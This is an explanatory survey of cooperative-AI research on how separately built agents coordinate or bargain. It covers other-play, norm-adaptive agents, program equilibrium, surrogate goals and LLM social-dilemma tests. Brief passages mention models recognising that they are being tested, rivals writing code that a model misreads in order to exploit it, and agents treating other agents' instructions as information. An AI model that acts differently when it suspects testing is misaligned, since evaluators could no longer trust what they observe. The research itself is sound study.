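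Cooperation may not require a special algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules. The agents were not told which kind they faced, so they had to work it out from the opponent's moves and adapt during the match. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

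When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. The explanation resembles that of Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that adapts during a match can be extorted, so other agents learn to extort it. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A developer could get this result by training its agent with a wide range of partners, which is much easier than building a LOLA agent. The result still depends on how the other agents in the training pool learn, and a developer doesn't control how its rivals train theirs.

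A developer that deploys an agent whose training has ended faces a further risk, because a rival can then train a new agent specifically to beat it. Weis and colleagues tried this with an agent that had trained only against the simple opponents, and the new agent learned to extort it. Piche and colleagues ran a similar test on a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The attacker, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, found no way to exploit it and ended up cooperating, though a more thorough search might find one. Foerster and colleagues also left open whether a more thorough search could find a way to exploit LOLA, which they had tested only against opponents that improve in small steps.

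## Experiments in which agents cooperate by different rules

Most of the experiments so far used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is obvious what cooperation means. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation gives each side 3/4. No other outcome has a larger total, a larger payoff for the worse-off player or a larger product of the two payoffs. Two developers could therefore disagree about fairness and still build agents that aim for the same outcome.

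Other games have several good outcomes, and everyone loses if the agents aim for different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) divides these games into two kinds. In a pure coordination problem, the players don't mind which good outcome they reach, like drivers who only need to keep to the same side of the road. In a bargaining problem, they prefer different ones.

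### When any shared choice would do

Agents trained separately often fail to coordinate even when they share the same reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must work together the first time they meet. In their simplest example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine. When it meets an agent from another training run, the two match about one time in nine and earn an average of 0.11. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose payoff distinguishes it from the rest.

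Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, leads agents to that lever. During training, the agent maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the shared payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable in the game, such as the nine levers. Always pulling "lever 3" yields a low payoff in training because the partner's lever 3 is usually a different one, whereas the 0.9 lever is the same for both players.

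Other-play was also tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents trained together by self-play scored 23.97 out of 25, but self-play agents from separate training runs scored 2.52 when paired. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Separately trained agents scored 22.07 when they used other-play and also trained to predict which cards were playable. Twenty human players averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

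Relabelling doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two agents choose twice between two identical levers, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Other-play rates the two plans equally. Agents with the same plan average 0.5 over the two rounds, while an agent that repeats and one that switches average −0.5. The paper proves that a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem and that no developer then gains by changing algorithm. But the developers would have to agree on an arbitrary rule in advance, which Hu and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

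Differences in how developers write the code seem to matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents with 11 versions of the code for Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, and agents from the same version scored 4.89. All the agents used other-play, so the experiment did not test what happens when developers choose different methods.

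Newer methods give agents more to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds what each partner is paying attention to as a signal that the others can read without prior agreement. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes off-belief learning, which starts by training agents to interpret past actions only by their literal meaning.

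Language models that haven't agreed on a convention may each treat a different one as natural. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. The first player can signal with a light without a penalty, or give up 5 to let the partner see the animal. Without an agreed code, revealing the animal is better because it guarantees a score of 5. In one match, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 read it as dog, because each had reasoned that its own reading was the usual one.

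A short instruction telling both players to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the guaranteed 5. It also made them too cautious in games where partners had to develop a convention as they played.

Newer models do much better when they can write a strategy as a program and test it. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents up to two hours to write programs that would play well with independently written ones. In one version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs from separate runs scored 7.3 together, compared with 4.8 for other-play agents. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, perhaps partly because the models had learned similar things in training. But compatibility depends partly on whether developers ask for it. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the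 more capable models wrote more specialized programs, whose scores fell further when they played with programs from other runs.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compared agents that insist on one of two equally good options with agents that accept either. In this pure coordination problem, the flexible agent did at least as well as the insistent ones against every partner, so self-interested developers would have good reason to choose it.

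### One game with three fair answers

Flexibility can lower payoffs when developers want different outcomes. Suppose the two delivery companies would save money by sharing a depot, but only if their agents choose the same one. The payoffs below come from the game that Stastny and colleagues used in both papers.

| | B chooses city depot | B chooses ring-road depot |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses city depot | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
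| A chooses ring-road depot | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three choices each maximize a reasonable welfare function. The city depot maximizes the companies' total payoff, which is 5 instead of 4. The ring-road depot maximizes the payoff of the worse-off company, which gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a shared coin every morning, or alternating, maximizes the product of their average payoffs. The companies then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 at either depot alone.

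If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would be the obvious choice, because it would give both companies the same average payoff without lowering the total. Here the payoffs are asymmetric, so each company has a reasonable argument for the depot it prefers.

The total also depends on the units each company uses. If B counted its payoffs in units half as large, the depots' payoffs would be (4, 2) and (2, 4), and their totals would be equal. The city depot has the higher total only if both companies measure their gains on the same scale. They may agree on a scale if the payoffs are money, but probably not if one cares about delivery times and the other about fuel. The coin toss has the highest product whatever units they use.

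Some demands cannot be justified this way. If the two possible outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but no welfare function that treats the players alike would choose it. A developer who insisted on it would be trying to exploit the other side.

Safety doesn't determine the choice between the depots either, because either depot gives each company more than it can guarantee itself. A can guarantee itself an average of 1.33 by choosing the city depot at random a third of the time, and B can guarantee itself an average of 0.67 by choosing it two thirds of the time.

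### What happened when the rules differed

Stastny and colleagues compared agents in four environments, two of which are bargaining problems:

| Environment | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do fair rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated depot game | No | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, each player has a colour. A player gains 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. The bargaining version has joint coins, which the players must pick up together, and solo coins, which only the player of the matching colour can take. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total reward but favours one player. Under an egalitarian rule, the other player may sometimes take a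 solo coin.

One type of agent was amTFT(w). Like learning tit-for-tat, it cooperates until it detects a defection and then punishes for a while, but its cooperative strategy can maximize any welfare function w. Stastny and colleagues set w to either the sum of payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The other type was LOLA, which shapes its partner's learning and has no explicit welfare function.

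Any single welfare function would have favoured one kind of agent, so they scored each outcome by every welfare function in the experiment and kept the highest result:

score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(breakdown)] / [w(best) − w(breakdown)]

"Breakdown" is the outcome when cooperation fails, and "best" is the outcome that w ranks highest. A pair that achieves the best outcome by either rule scores 1.

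In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. The working draft by Stastny and colleagues gives the average payoffs for the depot game, from 40 training runs of each kind:

| Agents | A's payoff | B's payoff |
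|---|---|---|
| Both maximize the sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximize the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalize inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalize inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One maximizes the sum, the other penalizes inequality | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

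The zeros result partly from the design. Stastny and colleagues discarded training runs in which an agent meant to maximize the sum learned the equal outcome instead, so the remaining agents were certain to insist on different depots.

LOLA is better evidence that separate training can cause the problem by itself, because nobody gave its agents a rule. Nearly every run settled on the city depot, the ring-road depot or alternating between them. When agents from different runs were paired, they earned about half of what they had earned with their training partners. They averaged 1.30 and 0.70, almost exactly the security levels of 1.33 and 0.67. On average, agents that had learned to cooperate earned their developers no more than choosing a depot at random, with suitable probabilities, would have.

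### Mistaking a different rule for cheating

In the depot game, each mismatched amTFT agent kept going to its own depot because it had not learned to do anything else, not to punish the other agent. In the Bargaining Coin Game, the agents also misjudged each other.

An amTFT agent detects defection by comparing its partner's reward with the reward the partner would have got from the cooperative move, which the agent works out from its own welfare function. If the agent maximizes the sum of the players' payoffs, the cooperative move is always to go for the joint coin. If the partner takes a solo coin to even out the payoffs, the agent treats the gain as defection and punishes the partner by waiting instead of picking up coins, so neither player earns anything.

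The delivery companies would have the same problem if one agent counted parcels equally and the other counted them in proportion to its company's vans. A strict test for defection protected learning tit-for-tat from an exploiter, but here it would only make the retaliation start sooner.

### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow more than one rule. Their version, amTFT(W), has a set W of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

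1. It starts with a welfare function from the set.
2. If its partner appears to be following a different welfare function, it draws again from the set.
3. If its partner appears to be defecting, it punishes as before.

The order of the last two steps matters, because the agent checks for a difference in rules before it treats anything as cheating.

In the Bargaining Coin Game, the scores in cross-play were as follows:

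| | Player 2 maximizes sum | Player 2 penalizes inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 maximizes sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Player 1 penalizes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player maximized the sum and the second penalized inequality, the pair scored 0.12. Making just one player flexible recovered most of the loss, raising the score to 0.69 when it was the second player and 0.91 when it was the first.

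With the two rules swapped, the pair scored 0.92 without any flexibility, probably because each agent was then following the rule that favoured its partner, so neither demanded more than the other was willing to give. Different rules cause the most trouble when each developer has chosen the rule that favours its own agent.

In the depot game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. This is a serious limit outside the laboratory, where a developer can't list every idea of fairness that a partner might have. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real companies may hide or misreport. And two agents could share a welfare function, such as equal gains, but disagree about how much a shared depot will save.

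### Why each developer wants the stubborn agent

Stastny and colleagues state that replacing an agent that follows one rule with one that accepts several never makes either side worse off. That is true if the partner insists on a single rule, but not if the partner is flexible. The earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues shows this with agents that announce which rules they accept and then choose at random among those they have in common. If a stubborn agent accepts only its developer's favourite rule, the developers' game is as follows:

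| | B deploys flexible agent | B deploys stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys flexible agent | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| A deploys stubborn agent | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B's agent is flexible, A gets 4 with a stubborn agent and 3 with a flexible one. If B's agent is stubborn, A gets 2 with a flexible agent and nothing with a stubborn one. B's payoffs follow the same pattern, so the developers are again playing Chicken. Each developer wants to have the only stubborn agent, so two flexible agents are not an equilibrium.

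In two equilibria, one developer deploys the stubborn agent and the other deploys one that gives way. In a third, each deploys the stubborn agent with probability 1/3. Their agents then get nothing one time in nine, and the developers' average payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33.

Protecting agents from losses can make this worse. Suppose stubborn agents eventually stop insisting and play safe, so that two of them playing each other earn about 1.33 and 0.67 instead of nothing. Stubbornness is then less risky. In the third equilibrium, each developer chooses it with probability 0.6, and the averages fall to 2.4 and 1.2. Roman and colleagues hoped that a safety guarantee would encourage developers to deploy cooperative agents, but here it makes them more likely to choose stubborn ones.

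An agent can also be stubborn by degrees. Suppose both agents choose a depot at random and draw again after every mismatch. If both choose evenly, they mismatch once on average before they match. If A's agent picks the city depot 90% of the time and B's still chooses evenly, they match just as quickly, but 90% of the matches are at the city depot. If both lean 90% towards their favourites, they again settle on each depot half the time, but only after four or five mismatches on average. Each developer therefore has a reason to bias its agent, even though both end up worse off if both do it.

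Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability is unavoidable. If A's agent is part of an equilibrium at the city depot, B can't get more than 1 against it, because otherwise B would have a reason to leave that equilibrium. For the same reason, A can't get more than 2 against an agent that is part of an equilibrium at the ring-road depot. When these two agents meet, A therefore gets at most 2 and B at most 1, whereas alternating would give them 3 and 1.5. They can do better only if at least one of them makes concessions that a stubborn rival could exploit.

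A developer gains most from stubbornness if its rival knows about it in time to give way. The working draft takes an example from Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining, in which a house buyer sends an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets that price, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to ask for $19,000. An AI agent that its developer cannot change after deployment is much like the buyer's agent, and two such agents can miss a deal that both developers wanted.

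Greater capability may not solve this. *Update for readers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different assumptions and make incompatible demands. The coding agents that coordinated well had instructions to be compatible with strangers. In the depot game, a developer who expects the other side's agent to follow such instructions earns more by telling its own agent to insist.

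## Proposals for agreeing on a way to cooperate

Even with norm-adaptive agents available, each developer in the depot game still wants to deploy the only stubborn agent. Developers could instead agree on a rule before deployment, let their agents read each other's code, make failed negotiations less harmful, or adopt public rules. (Sharing the city depot pays company A 4 and company B 1, sharing the ring-road depot pays each of them 2, and using different depots pays nothing.)

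### Agreeing before deployment

The most direct solution is a single system that acts for both companies, so that no agents have to bargain. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this with building separate systems that have compatible features. Developers could agree on:

- a welfare function, with a policy for identifying and punishing breaches
- a procedure for high-stakes negotiations
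- instructions for the people who rate the agents' behaviour during training
- written guidelines on how agents should bargain

Developers may be unable to set an agent's idea of fairness directly, because machine learning can leave it implicit in everything the agent has learned. They would have to agree on rewards and training environments instead. Even that may not be enough, since LOLA agents from separate runs of the same training method settled on different depots.

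Torges models the choice of features as a game like the depot game, in which each developer prefers different features but both want to match. The result depends on timing:

- **One developer moves first:** The other adapts. If A's agent already insists on the city depot, B gets 1 by matching it and nothing otherwise.
- **Both move at once:** They may or may not match. In the depot game's mixed equilibrium, A's developer chooses the city depot with probability 2/3 and B's with probability 1/3. Their agents are incompatible five times in nine, and the companies average 1.33 and 0.67, which are just their security levels.
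- **Both keep releasing new versions:** A developer may accept failures now in the hope that its rival will give way later.

Coordination is therefore close to certain only if one developer is clearly ahead. In a close race, both developers may settle on their designs before either sees the other's.

If the developers reach an agreement, Torges expects it to need little enforcement. Once both agents use the city depot, a developer that switches alone gets nothing. This holds when the developers only have to choose the same depot, but many real interactions also offer a chance to cheat. A developer could agree to maximize the sum of payoffs and then deploy an exploiter, or it could misreport its own payoffs. The other developer would then need a way to inspect the agent or detect the breach.

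Developers may find it easier to agree than their agents would, because they know less about who will benefit. Suppose neither company knows yet whether it will be in A's position or B's, and each thinks both are equally likely. Each then expects 2.5 from the city depot, 2 from the ring-road depot and 2.25 from alternating, so both prefer the city depot. A company that already knows it will be in B's position has no reason to accept this argument, so developers would do best to agree early. Torges warns against leaving the problem to more capable agents later, because every method of choosing between rules favours someone, so the agents would have to bargain over the method too.

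Agents also need compatible beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carried out the threat, so it should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 20%. If the threatener expects the target to put this chance at 30%, but the target puts it at 10%, the target refuses and a committed threatener carries out the threat. If the threatener had known the target's estimate, it would have had no reason to make the threat. Torges calls this the prior selection problem. Developers could reduce it by agreeing on how their agents will estimate such probabilities from data that both can see. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would not work, because the target would gain by understating its own.

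Whether self-interested developers would join depends partly on how hard it is to reach and run an agreement. Torges expects compatible features to be easier than a joint system, which requires two organisations to work as one. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem, whereas they routinely use technical standards to do so. Joint projects such as Concorde and CERN had other purposes, mainly sharing costs. These comparisons are evidence by analogy, and agreeing on a plug or a file format is easier than agreeing on who gets the larger share.

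### Agents that read each other's code

A developer can rely on an agreement more easily if its agent can check what the other agent will do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each developer submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the formal definition of his solution, program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs where neither developer gains by changing only its own.

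The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, two copies earn 3/4 each. A developer that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1/4, so neither developer gains by switching, even if the agents meet only once.

This approach is fragile because the programs must match exactly. If one developer adds a blank line or renames a variable, both agents defect. Two companies would have to deploy identical code, so they would already need to have agreed on a design.

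In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analysed agents that look at what another agent's program does instead of how its developer wrote it. Their main example is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other agent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

Two DUPOC agents cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. This is counterintuitive, because each agent can prove that the other cooperates only by proving that the other finds a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the agents would do, around 95% expected defection. The agents cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were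 provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both agents will cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both agents would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, and the agents find it.

The same logic can lead to defection. An agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect sounds friendlier than DUPOC, but two copies of it defect because each can prove that the other will defect.

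DUPOC also cooperates with some agents whose programs differ from its own. One such agent cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Small differences in wording no longer matter, and neither does the programming language.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC fits the argument from self-interest better than the risk-capital agent does. It never cooperates with an agent that defects, so it always gets at least 1/4 and needs no risk capital. Its rival can never get more than 3/4, because it could get 1 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates. So two developers who both deploy DUPOC are in equilibrium, and their agents cooperate in the first round.

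Real systems would have to meet several demanding conditions:

- **Access:** Each agent must see the other's program and know that this is the program that will actually run. Companies may not want to reveal it.
- **Provable behaviour:** An agent that means to cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse gets defection. This is a serious obstacle for agents built on large neural networks, whose behaviour does not follow from a few readable rules.
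- **Time:** Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer. Giving both agents the right proof to check first would reduce this to a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a working version could run on an ordinary computer, but left open how to build one and how much two versions could differ.

Agents can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. If each agent looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least 90% probability, and cooperates with that probability itself if it finds one, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

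Language models could make the idea more practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters, which infer what the other agent's code means instead of proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submit Python programs that read the opponent's code before playing. But an agent that relies on a model's reading is no longer guaranteed to be safe from exploitation, because a rival could write code that the model misunderstands.

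Agents also can't settle which way to cooperate just by reading each other's code. Two agents in the depot game might each correctly prove that the other is going to a different depot. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that binding commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its security level. This is the same problem of too many equilibria that arises with the folk theorem. Critch and colleagues also left open how to build an agent that tries for mutual cooperation and, if that fails, for the next best outcome that both sides can accept.

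The ability to prove commitments can even cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may make the demand before either learns the other has done the same.

### Making disagreement less costly

Developers who can't agree on how to share the gains may still agree to make conflict less harmful. They could do this with a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play that leaves no side worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done.

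Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example in which a company threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a competitor leaves a local market. Suppose that leaving would cost the competitor $200 and earn the threatener $200, and that the advertising would cost the competitor $500. The competitor's developer now gives its agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about preventing the threatener from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead. The payoffs in dollars, with the threatener's first, are:

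| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to advertise | 200, −200 | −100, −500 |
| Threat to burn money | 200, −200 | −100, 0 |

If the agent refuses 30% of the time, the threatener earns $110 on average with either threat. The competitor's average loss falls from $290 to $140, without anyone having to decide who deserves the market.

A surrogate goal offers no protection against exploitation, because the competitor still gives in as often as before. The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the new goal, and even then has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The developer could give the threatener a reason by making its agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but that would change how the agent responds to anyone who ignores the surrogate goal.

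Both sides can also change how they play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country has a representative who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat conflicting demands as being as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones.

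The argument that neither country ends up worse off makes two assumptions:

1. Representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play.
2. If two games are the same except for the names of the moves and the scale of each player's payoffs, representatives play them in the same way.

Under these assumptions, the representatives make conflicting demands exactly when they would have gone to war. Neither country needs to know how often that would have happened. Even under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. The problem becomes much easier if the players can create new options with any feasible payoffs.

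The second assumption could fail if an agent becomes more aggressive after noticing that the conflict is no longer dangerous. Oesterheld and colleagues tested something close to this with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a sequence of three prompts worked much better. They first prompted the model to identify whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then to translate that threat into the ordinary one, and finally to respond to the translation, with no mention of surrogate goals in the last prompt.

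Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to the two kinds of threat about as well as the three-step method did, but it had more side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' responses by about 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. These results show that developers can give a language model a surrogate goal in simple cases. The models dated from about 2024 and could only give in or refuse. No real opponent chose between the two threats, so it is unknown whether threateners would switch to threatening the surrogate goal.

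### Finding improvements in more games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the idea with token games. The agents choose between labels that have no effect of their own, and the developers commit in advance to actions and payments for each combination of labels. Applied to the depot game, their method gives these payoffs:

| | B's agent announces city | B's agent announces ring road |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent announces city | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
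| A's agent announces ring road | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both agents announce the ring road, the companies use the city depot and A pays B 1. If the announcements differ, the companies share the city depot on two mornings in five and B gives its gains to A. Each of A's payoffs is now half the original plus 2, and B's are unchanged, so the agents have the same reasons as before to choose each label. A is never worse off and often gains, but B gains nothing.

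Payments make improvements easier to find but harder to agree on. In 350,000 randomly generated games with three to nine actions per player, the original method of giving agents different goals produced an improvement in 6.4% of games, and token games with payments did so in 46.3%. But in 33% of all games, payments could help only one player. Even when both could gain, they often preferred different improvements. Under the improvement one player liked best, the other got about 9% of the most it could have gained, compared with 46% under the original method. Random games may differ a lot from the ones that companies' agents will play.

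In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, an outside investor could help both companies gain. The players always take the outcome with the highest total payoff but keep only what their agents' announcements would have earned them. They sell the rest to the investor in advance. In the depot game, the rest is 5 when the announcements differ, 1 when both agents announce the ring road and nothing when both announce the city. It averages 3 if the agents play the mixed equilibrium. If the investor pays 3 and the companies split it equally, their average payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17. The investor must have no influence on the agents, and the companies must not commit to any announcements before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising that their announcements would differ.

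These schemes need binding commitments, but the agents may not always have to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify after play.

### Why a developer might still refuse

An improvement that benefits everyone if they all join may still not attract a self-interested developer. DiGiovanni gives three reasons. Rivals who join may demand more because conflict has become less damaging, rivals who stay out may also demand more for the same reason, and the parties may insist on different improvements.

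The depot game shows how serious the first problem can be. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that programs renegotiate. If their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both. According to DiGiovanni, one version leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. Two stubborn agents would then get at least 2 and 1 instead of nothing. If they get exactly that, the developers' game is:

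| | B deploys flexible agent | B deploys stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys flexible agent | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| A deploys stubborn agent | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |

A stubborn agent now never earns less than a flexible one, and it earns more against a flexible rival. If both developers deploy stubborn agents, their payoffs are 2 and 1. Without renegotiation, they would average 2.67 and 1.33 in the equilibrium where each deploys a stubborn agent a third of the time. An improvement that is safe for any given pair of agents can therefore leave developers worse off when they choose their agents expecting it.

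DiGiovanni's main safeguard is participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins. But an agent that is stubborn towards everyone meets this condition, even if its developer made it stubborn only because the developer expected renegotiation. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not join. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. It would also be hard to check, because it depends on what a developer would have done in other circumstances.

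The 2024 paper gives conditions under which self-interested agents would all choose the same improvement. The agents must commit at the same time, hold particular beliefs about rivals who don't take part, and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni says all three assumptions need more work, and that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation.

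Developers could also rule out these improvements by accident. A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. A rule against changing an AI system's goals without human approval is usually sensible, but it would stop the agent from adopting a surrogate goal in time if no human were available to approve the change.

### Public rules

Developers who never negotiate with each other could still follow the same published rules. Some already publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should treat instructions from other parties' agents as information, not orders, and cooperate with those agents where appropriate. Under OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec, instructions that reach a model through tools or quoted text have no authority by default.

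These rules help determine whom an agent obeys, which protects its developer from manipulation. They don't define a fair share of a joint gain or how long an agent should withhold cooperation after a breach, so two agents could both follow them and still insist on different depots.

Agent protocols deal mostly with communication. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe their abilities, exchange messages and track joint tasks. With these protocols, two delivery agents could exchange offers in a shared format, but they would still need their own rules for deciding which offers to accept.

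A public rule for cooperation would have to fill these gaps. For the depots, the rule might be to alternate unless both agents prefer something else, and to withhold cooperation for one day after an unexplained absence. Such a rule would require little trust at first, because anyone could read it, but developers would still need evidence that other agents follow it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties they could test, including whether an agent keeps commitments even to its own disadvantage, follows the norms it recognises, penalises those who break them and resists exploitation. It warns that good behaviour in a simple game is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can alter how current language models act, and because models may recognise that they are being tested.

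A developer would have good reason to follow a rule that most others already follow. If every other agent alternates between depots, an agent that insists on one of them fails half the time. Deciding who writes the rule is harder, because each developer gains from a standard that favours its own position. Torges suggests that standards bodies such as the IEEE and ISO could host the negotiations and combine several issues, so that a company that gives way on one can gain on another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) offers a way to compare some rules without predicting how agents will play under them. If every possible result under one rule is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding result under another, nobody has a reason to object to the first rule. This method can't rank rules that differ in who gains more.

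Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against those already in use. Torges expects that later developers would then adapt to the first, as in the version of the toy model where one developer moves first. Their agents would be compatible, but the requirement would also reward whoever deploys first and could encourage developers to rush.

Competition law may limit all of these arrangements, since they could also help rival companies to collude. Torges leaves open how far.

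## Experiments with language-model agents

A developer can now make an agent by choosing an existing language model and telling it what to pursue, without training one. The argument that self-interested developers would deploy cooperative agents then depends on how these models behave when told to earn as much as possible, and on whether the cooperative ones earn more for their owners.

### What models do in a single encounter

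*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where everyone gains if all cooperate but at least one player has a reason to defect. It told every model to maximize its own points.

| Game | Cooperative move | Payoff each if all cooperate | Payoff each if all defect | Payoff from defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
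| Traveler's Dilemma | Name the highest price, $5 | 5 | 2 | up to 6 |
| Trust Game | First player invests, second shares the return | 10 | 4 | 20 for the second player |
| Public Goods Game, three players | Contribute | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also takes $2 from the other. A player therefore always earns more by undercutting the other by a dollar than by matching their price, so two rational players will both name $2.

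The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and one without. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07. The newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13 as a result.

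This means a developer can't rely on a model to cooperate after telling it to maximize its payoff. It isn't evidence against the argument, though, because a safe agent can rarely cooperate in a single round.

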